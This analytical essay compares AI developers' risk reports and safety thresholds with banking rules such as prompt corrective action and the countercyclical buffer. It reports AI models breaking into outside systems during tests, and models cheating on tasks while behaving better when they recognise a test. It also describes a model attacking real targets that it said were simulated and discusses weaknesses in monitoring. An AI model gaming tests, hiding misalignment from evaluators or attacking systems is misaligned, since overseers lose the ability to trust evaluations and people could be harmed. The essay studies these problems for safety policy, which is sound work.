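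Mowshowitz would call the risk at least "low" and perhaps "medium", but notes that these terms aren't strictly defined. Without definitions, nobody can tell how much the rating changed. "Very low" could mean one chance in 10,000 and "low" one in 1,000, or the two could be almost the same. Under the break-even rule, a tenfold rise in the chance of harm would justify spending ten times as much on precautions. Anthropic could publish a range for each term without revealing anything about its models.

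### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Mowshowitz summarizes the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's February argument about automated research.

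Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the August report, without the wider access to staff and data that Anthropic has since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made small changes after the company commented but did not alter its conclusions.

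A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it cannot show whether the monitors work as described. One METR staff member separately tested the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic described them as no worse than those it already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then realised his reading depended on how bad the known weaknesses were.

METR had also agreed with the earlier reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from that summer's models was low. In the spring, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low, but it found several supporting claims weak and relied partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

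Two later facts weaken that kind of support. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems in January, and nobody knew. This happened in a hacking test without the usual safeguards, so it does not contradict the clean record in public use, but it shows that a serious incident could go unreported. Anthropic also never released Model 2, so that model has no public record.

METR may soon have better evidence, because Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the periods of the break-ins.

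### Mowshowitz's objections and Anthropic's confidence

Mowshowitz is grateful that Anthropic published so much, including its own mistakes, and thinks current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But reading the argument left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk is low, because a company with this much evidence should have had better reasons. With current methods, though, a company might have no better argument even for a safe model, so the loss of confidence should be small.

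The objection to Claim 7 is more damaging. Anthropic designed its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so showing that they block those eight reveals little about whether they would block a ninth. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on the examples it was trained on. The economists who explained the Mexican crisis of 1994 had the same problem when their equation was applied to the Asian crises.

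The Hugging Face attack was something like an out-of-sample test of the list of eight pathways. Mowshowitz reads most of the damage as incidental, with agents corrupting OpenAI's training process as they pursued their tasks, whereas the pathways mostly describe deliberate schemes. This contrast is partly unfair to Anthropic, because its definitions count harm from a misaligned action whether or not the model intended it. Still, a company that looks for sabotage may not notice a model that does similar damage while trying to finish its work.

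Mowshowitz also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or the chance to gain a great deal. Every test would miss such misalignment even though it would be present whenever it mattered, so calling it context-dependent should not make anyone less worried. On Claim 6, Mowshowitz argues that if pervasive misalignment has gone undetected, the company has probably not prevented the harm either. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely".

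Anthropic bases some of its confidence on the incidents. Each of the four involved a single copy of Claude working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination, no wider goals and no attempt to hide anything, and in some cases the model tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

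These points support the narrow claim that the models were not pursuing a hidden plan. They are less reassuring about recklessness, because Anthropic uses its models for long, difficult tasks with access to its own systems, and a model could also do harm by taking reckless steps to finish a task.

### Why good test results can mislead

Replacing a weak safety argument with a simple behavioural score, such as how often a model misbehaves in tests, can still leave severe misalignment undetected. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the model's surroundings were real.

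Such scores are harder to trust when a model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass the alignment assessment.

Suppose one model in ten is misaligned. An aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that does not recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 1.2%. If a misaligned model recognises 80% of tests and always passes those, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.8%, while a failure raises it from 10% to 29%. With this kind of evaluation awareness, a pass is therefore very weak evidence that a model is aligned, but a failure is still informative.

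Anthropic observed the effect directly after training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward at any cost, which made the model cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Mowshowitz reports that it cheated significantly less when researchers described the task as a test for cheating. Its written reasoning often showed that it was holding back because the test called for good behaviour. Before the training, describing the task this way made no significant difference. A tester who used only that description would therefore have underestimated cheating more in the trained model than in the original.

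Newer models behaved better in replays of the 2026 incidents, but the improvement is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The AI Security Institute replayed its own incident and reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. If a model attacked in 80% of the tests it did not recognise and in none of those it did, its overall rate would fall to 30% if it recognised 62.5% of tests, with no change in how it treated real targets.

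The 30% figure could also overstate the danger. In Anthropic's replay, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and a model that attacks only what it correctly takes to be fake may be harmless. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when its targets were real. It attacked just as often when the AI Security Institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

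Anthropic restarted a model from the middle of a real incident, which is more informative than a score alone. Researchers can change one fact in the record at a time and check whether the model's stated reason for an action affected what it did. They cannot be sure that the model treats the edited record as real. The method also requires an incident to start from, so Anthropic could not have used it to get a warning about Mythos 5 before the first attack.

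## Rules that tie action to an alarm

The IMF's staff, the Irish central bank and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were all free not to act on a warning. A rule can remove that freedom by specifying in advance what must happen when an indicator crosses its threshold. The United States adopted such a rule for banks in 1991, and the crash of 2008 tested it severely.

### Prompt corrective action

Before 1991, American regulators chose for themselves how to deal with a weak bank. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, the regulators' work neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. The regulators had strong powers but preferred to work informally with banks. Later that year, Congress passed a law on "prompt corrective action", which requires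 regulators to impose harsher restrictions as a bank's capital falls.

The table gives the levels in force in 2011. Tier 1 capital is the highest-quality kind, mostly the owners' own funds.

| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
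| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Tighter restrictions, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

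A bank that fails any one test drops to the lower category. With ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5%, it would be undercapitalised because of the last figure alone. If regulators find a bank unsafe, after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing, they may also treat it as weaker than its ratios indicate. They have some room to delay a closure, but otherwise cannot treat a bank as stronger than its ratios indicate.

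### An accurate alarm that came too late

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed how the law worked between 2006 and September 2010. In that time 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse:

- 270 failed.
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end.
- 46 closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund that insures deposits.
- 30 recovered.

Another 25 banks failed without setting off the alarm, so the alarm preceded 92% of failures. The country had about 8,600 banks in 2006, and the alarm sounded for under 4% of those that did not fail. These rates give a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.04, lower than any in the studies of currency and banking crises.

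Yet all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never set off the alarm. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower where the law had applied, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009.

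The ratio looks so good because it doesn't account for timing. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for six months or less when they failed, and 108 of the 270 were already in one of the two lowest categories when the alarm first sounded.

Capital is a late warning sign because a bank reduces it only when it records a loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital, and borrowers have stopped paying on $10 million of loans, half of which it will never recover. Its leverage ratio is 6% until it records a loss. After it records the first $1 million, the ratio is just above 5%, the minimum for a well-capitalised bank. After it records all $5 million, the ratio is about 1% and regulators must close the bank.

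The size of the fund's losses also suggests that the reported capital was wrong. If regulators closed a bank at exactly 2% capital and its books were accurate, its assets would cover its debts and the fund would lose nothing. Running and selling a failed bank costs money, but probably not 28% of its assets.

Unpaid loans gave an earlier warning. The table shows them as a share of assets.

| | Banks that later failed | Healthy banks |
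|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| End of 2007 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| End of 2008 | 8.7% | 2.2% |

GAO also tested earnings, holdings of easily sold securities, reliance on unstable funding, and the concentration of a bank's loans in one sector of the economy. For early 2008, a model combining such indicators estimated the chance of failure within a year at about 20% for the banks that would fail without setting off the legal alarm, and about 3% for healthy banks. Most of the indicators came from research published in the 1990s, which limits the influence of hindsight on the results, but GAO designed the concentration measure after the crisis.

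Regulators had noticed much of this. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for the last 21 months. But of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 and had detailed reviews, half faced no enforcement action until their last six months. The law forced regulators to act on the late warning but let them decide how to respond to the early ones, and they used that discretion much as they had before 1991.

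GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider a second, earlier trigger. The regulators generally agreed, and 26 of 28 experts surveyed thought a trigger based on the quality of a bank's loans would help. A council of regulators replied to Congress in December 2011 with further steps "that could be considered", according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011).

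An earlier trigger would also produce more false alarms. In GAO's model, a rise of one standard deviation in unpaid loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%, so about 92% of such banks would survive the year. Under the break-even rule, mandatory action at that point is worth taking only if the loss it averts is more than about 13 times its cost. That could justify an extra inspection or a temporary ban on dividends, but not closing the bank.

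The comparison of losses probably understates what the law achieved. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, and a bank that avoided failure this way would not appear among the failures. They also said that the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it, and that the law helped state regulators resist pressure to keep failing banks open. But the law could do little for a bank whose losses already exceeded its capital.

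### The countercyclical buffer

Basel III includes a rule with an earlier indicator and a weaker obligation. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a boom and can use in a bust. Its guide is the credit gap, which can give several years' warning. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide suggests no buffer, and at 10 points or more it suggests 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between,

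suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities may choose a different figure if they explain why. Mehta calls this "guided discretion" in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) and argues that the gap is useful because officials have to justify their decision publicly against a common number, even though the gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from the healthy growth of a financial system.

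Officials sometimes depart from the guide. From July 2023 Britain required a buffer of 2%, although its credit gap was well below zero, because the Bank of England wanted capital that it could release in a sudden shock. This override made the requirement stricter. A count of how often officials followed the guide would be of little use unless it separated overrides like this one from those in which officials explained away a high gap, the habit that Congress tried to stop in 1991.

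### Proposals for AI

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Developers' safety policies apply this idea, and governments have begun to require such policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require them too. It describes how California and New York require large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass it. These estimates give the authorities time to prepare, which the American bank rule often failed to give them.

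Key risk indicators are measured quantities with several thresholds, each tied to a preset response. For example, a developer might monitor all use of a model that solves 15 of 40 hacking exercises, offer one that solves 25 only to approved customers, and stop training one that solves 35. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a similar framework in 2025. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. For biological risks, the framework suggests public question sets. Outsiders can check the scores, but these stop being useful once models score near the maximum.

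Mehta proposes a two-layer system, based on Basel III, for models that developers use internally. The first layer is meant to get each warning to someone who must act on it. Company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists who are independent of the company and already have responses prepared, such as disconnecting a model from the network.

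The second layer would set the strength of a model's safeguards from three measures, much as risk-weighted assets determine a bank's capital:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

red-team hours = Σ (hours of testing × tester's independence × tester's access)

robustness = how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions

Access counts as 1 for a tester who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it requests. If a company's own staff scored 0.3 for independence (an invented figure), 100 hours of their testing with full access would count as 30 hours. 100 hours from a fully independent tester who could only send requests would count as 20, which gives the company a reason to give outsiders more access.

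Safeguards would also tighten across the industry when total compute at risk grew quickly. But the formula scores autonomy and reach from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. If every company's models became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would stay the same and the total would not reflect the increase. The system would then have to rely on the benchmark trends and tests for dangerous abilities that Mehta adds as a supplement.

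The formula also gives sealed-off models a very low score, though the most capable ones get a small minimum. It would have understated the risk from the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026, because Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests had no internet access.

Mehta concedes that an AI model has no balance sheet to audit, that its abilities can change within weeks, and that precise-looking scores could give false assurance. Nobody has tried the system yet. It would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the American agencies Mehta suggests for the job have no power to compel reports.

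Other proposals would let a government stop a model regardless of what its developer had promised. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the British House of Commons, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so a company need not act when its own assessment differs from the institute's. But as the committee notes, most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction, so a British order might keep a model off the British market without stopping its development.

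The same week, California's governor released an expert panel's recommendations, which Johnson (2026) describes as sweeping in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

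In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposes a rule that would compel a decision rather than a particular action. Developers and intelligence officials would meet every week to discuss the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents, and one White House official would be accountable for what happened next. The meetings could reveal a danger that no threshold covers, but the official could still decide to do nothing.

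| Rule or proposal | Who sets the line | Who may overrule the alarm | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Congress and the regulators | Almost nobody | Regulators need evidence of unsafe practice to be stricter than the ratios |
| Countercyclical buffer | Basel Committee | National authorities | Any that they can defend publicly |
| If-then commitments and voluntary risk indicators | The developer | The developer | Its own tests and arguments |
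| Mehta's two-layer system | Government coordinator, with developers' advice | The coordinator | Standard reports and measures, with public reasons |
| British committee's proposals | Government, answerable to Parliament | Government | Independently checked safety evidence |
| California panel's proposals | The state | The state | Independent tests throughout development and use |
| Weekly council | No fixed line | One White House official | A classified assessment of recent incidents |

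Moving the decision from developers to a government removes the profit incentive to overrule an alarm, but it creates other dangers. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of favour, and suggests court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

### Honouring a threshold that seems wrong

Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a developer's threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He thinks the developer should honour the threshold anyway, even if doing so has some real drawbacks. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the alarm does not count, and a commitment made in advance is supposed to prevent that. But Mowshowitz accepts the main objection, that nobody will write a strict rule if it can never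 be relaxed. American state laws may make this problem worse, because a developer that has to follow its own framework has a reason to promise less.

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict threshold flags 40 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, and a loose threshold flags 5 of each. Each delay costs $50 million and averts a $1 billion loss if the model is dangerous. Of the models flagged by the strict threshold, developers can write a persuasive safety argument for 24 dangerous and 81 safe ones, and can demonstrate a specific fault in the test for about 1 dangerous and 27 safe ones.

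| Rule | Models delayed | Dangerous models delayed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, no exceptions | 130 | 40 | $33.5 billion |
| Strict threshold, waived for a demonstrated fault in the test | 102 | 39 | $33.9 billion |
| Strict threshold, waived for any persuasive argument | 25 | 16 | $14.8 billion |
| Loose threshold, no exceptions | 10 | 5 | $4.5 billion |

On these numbers, Mowshowitz is right that the rule loses most of its benefit if it is waived for any persuasive argument. The objection is also right, because a loose threshold with no exceptions does worst. A narrow exception for faulty tests gives up almost none of the benefit and might make a developer willing to accept the strict threshold.

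The result depends on the cost of acting. If each delay cost $400 million, enforcing the threshold without exceptions would lose $12 billion overall, while waiving it for any persuasive argument would gain $6 billion. Strict enforcement therefore makes the most sense for cheaper responses, such as extra monitoring or tighter security. For a long delay, a developer should be able to present further evidence, preferably to someone who does not profit from the release.

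### How developers changed their thresholds in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. According to Mehta, version 3.0 of its policy replaced commitments to pause or halt with safety roadmaps and risk reports. In November, after months of dispute about how close it was to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the company announced that it had met the threshold. This did not automatically trigger a pause.

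Anthropic also reworded the thresholds. Mowshowitz found the new definition for automated research harder to parse but acceptable. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other ways a model could help. Google's new lower capability levels, by contrast, could give earlier warning.

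A developer that loosens a rule isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly made good decisions about what to release and when, and expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. But the case for changing a rule should be much stronger when a model is waiting for release.

When a developer makes a material change to its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers could go further by applying a looser threshold only to models they have not yet tested, and by reporting the next few results under both the old and new definitions. Mehta similarly suggests that each company publish its own risk score beside one calculated by a standard method.
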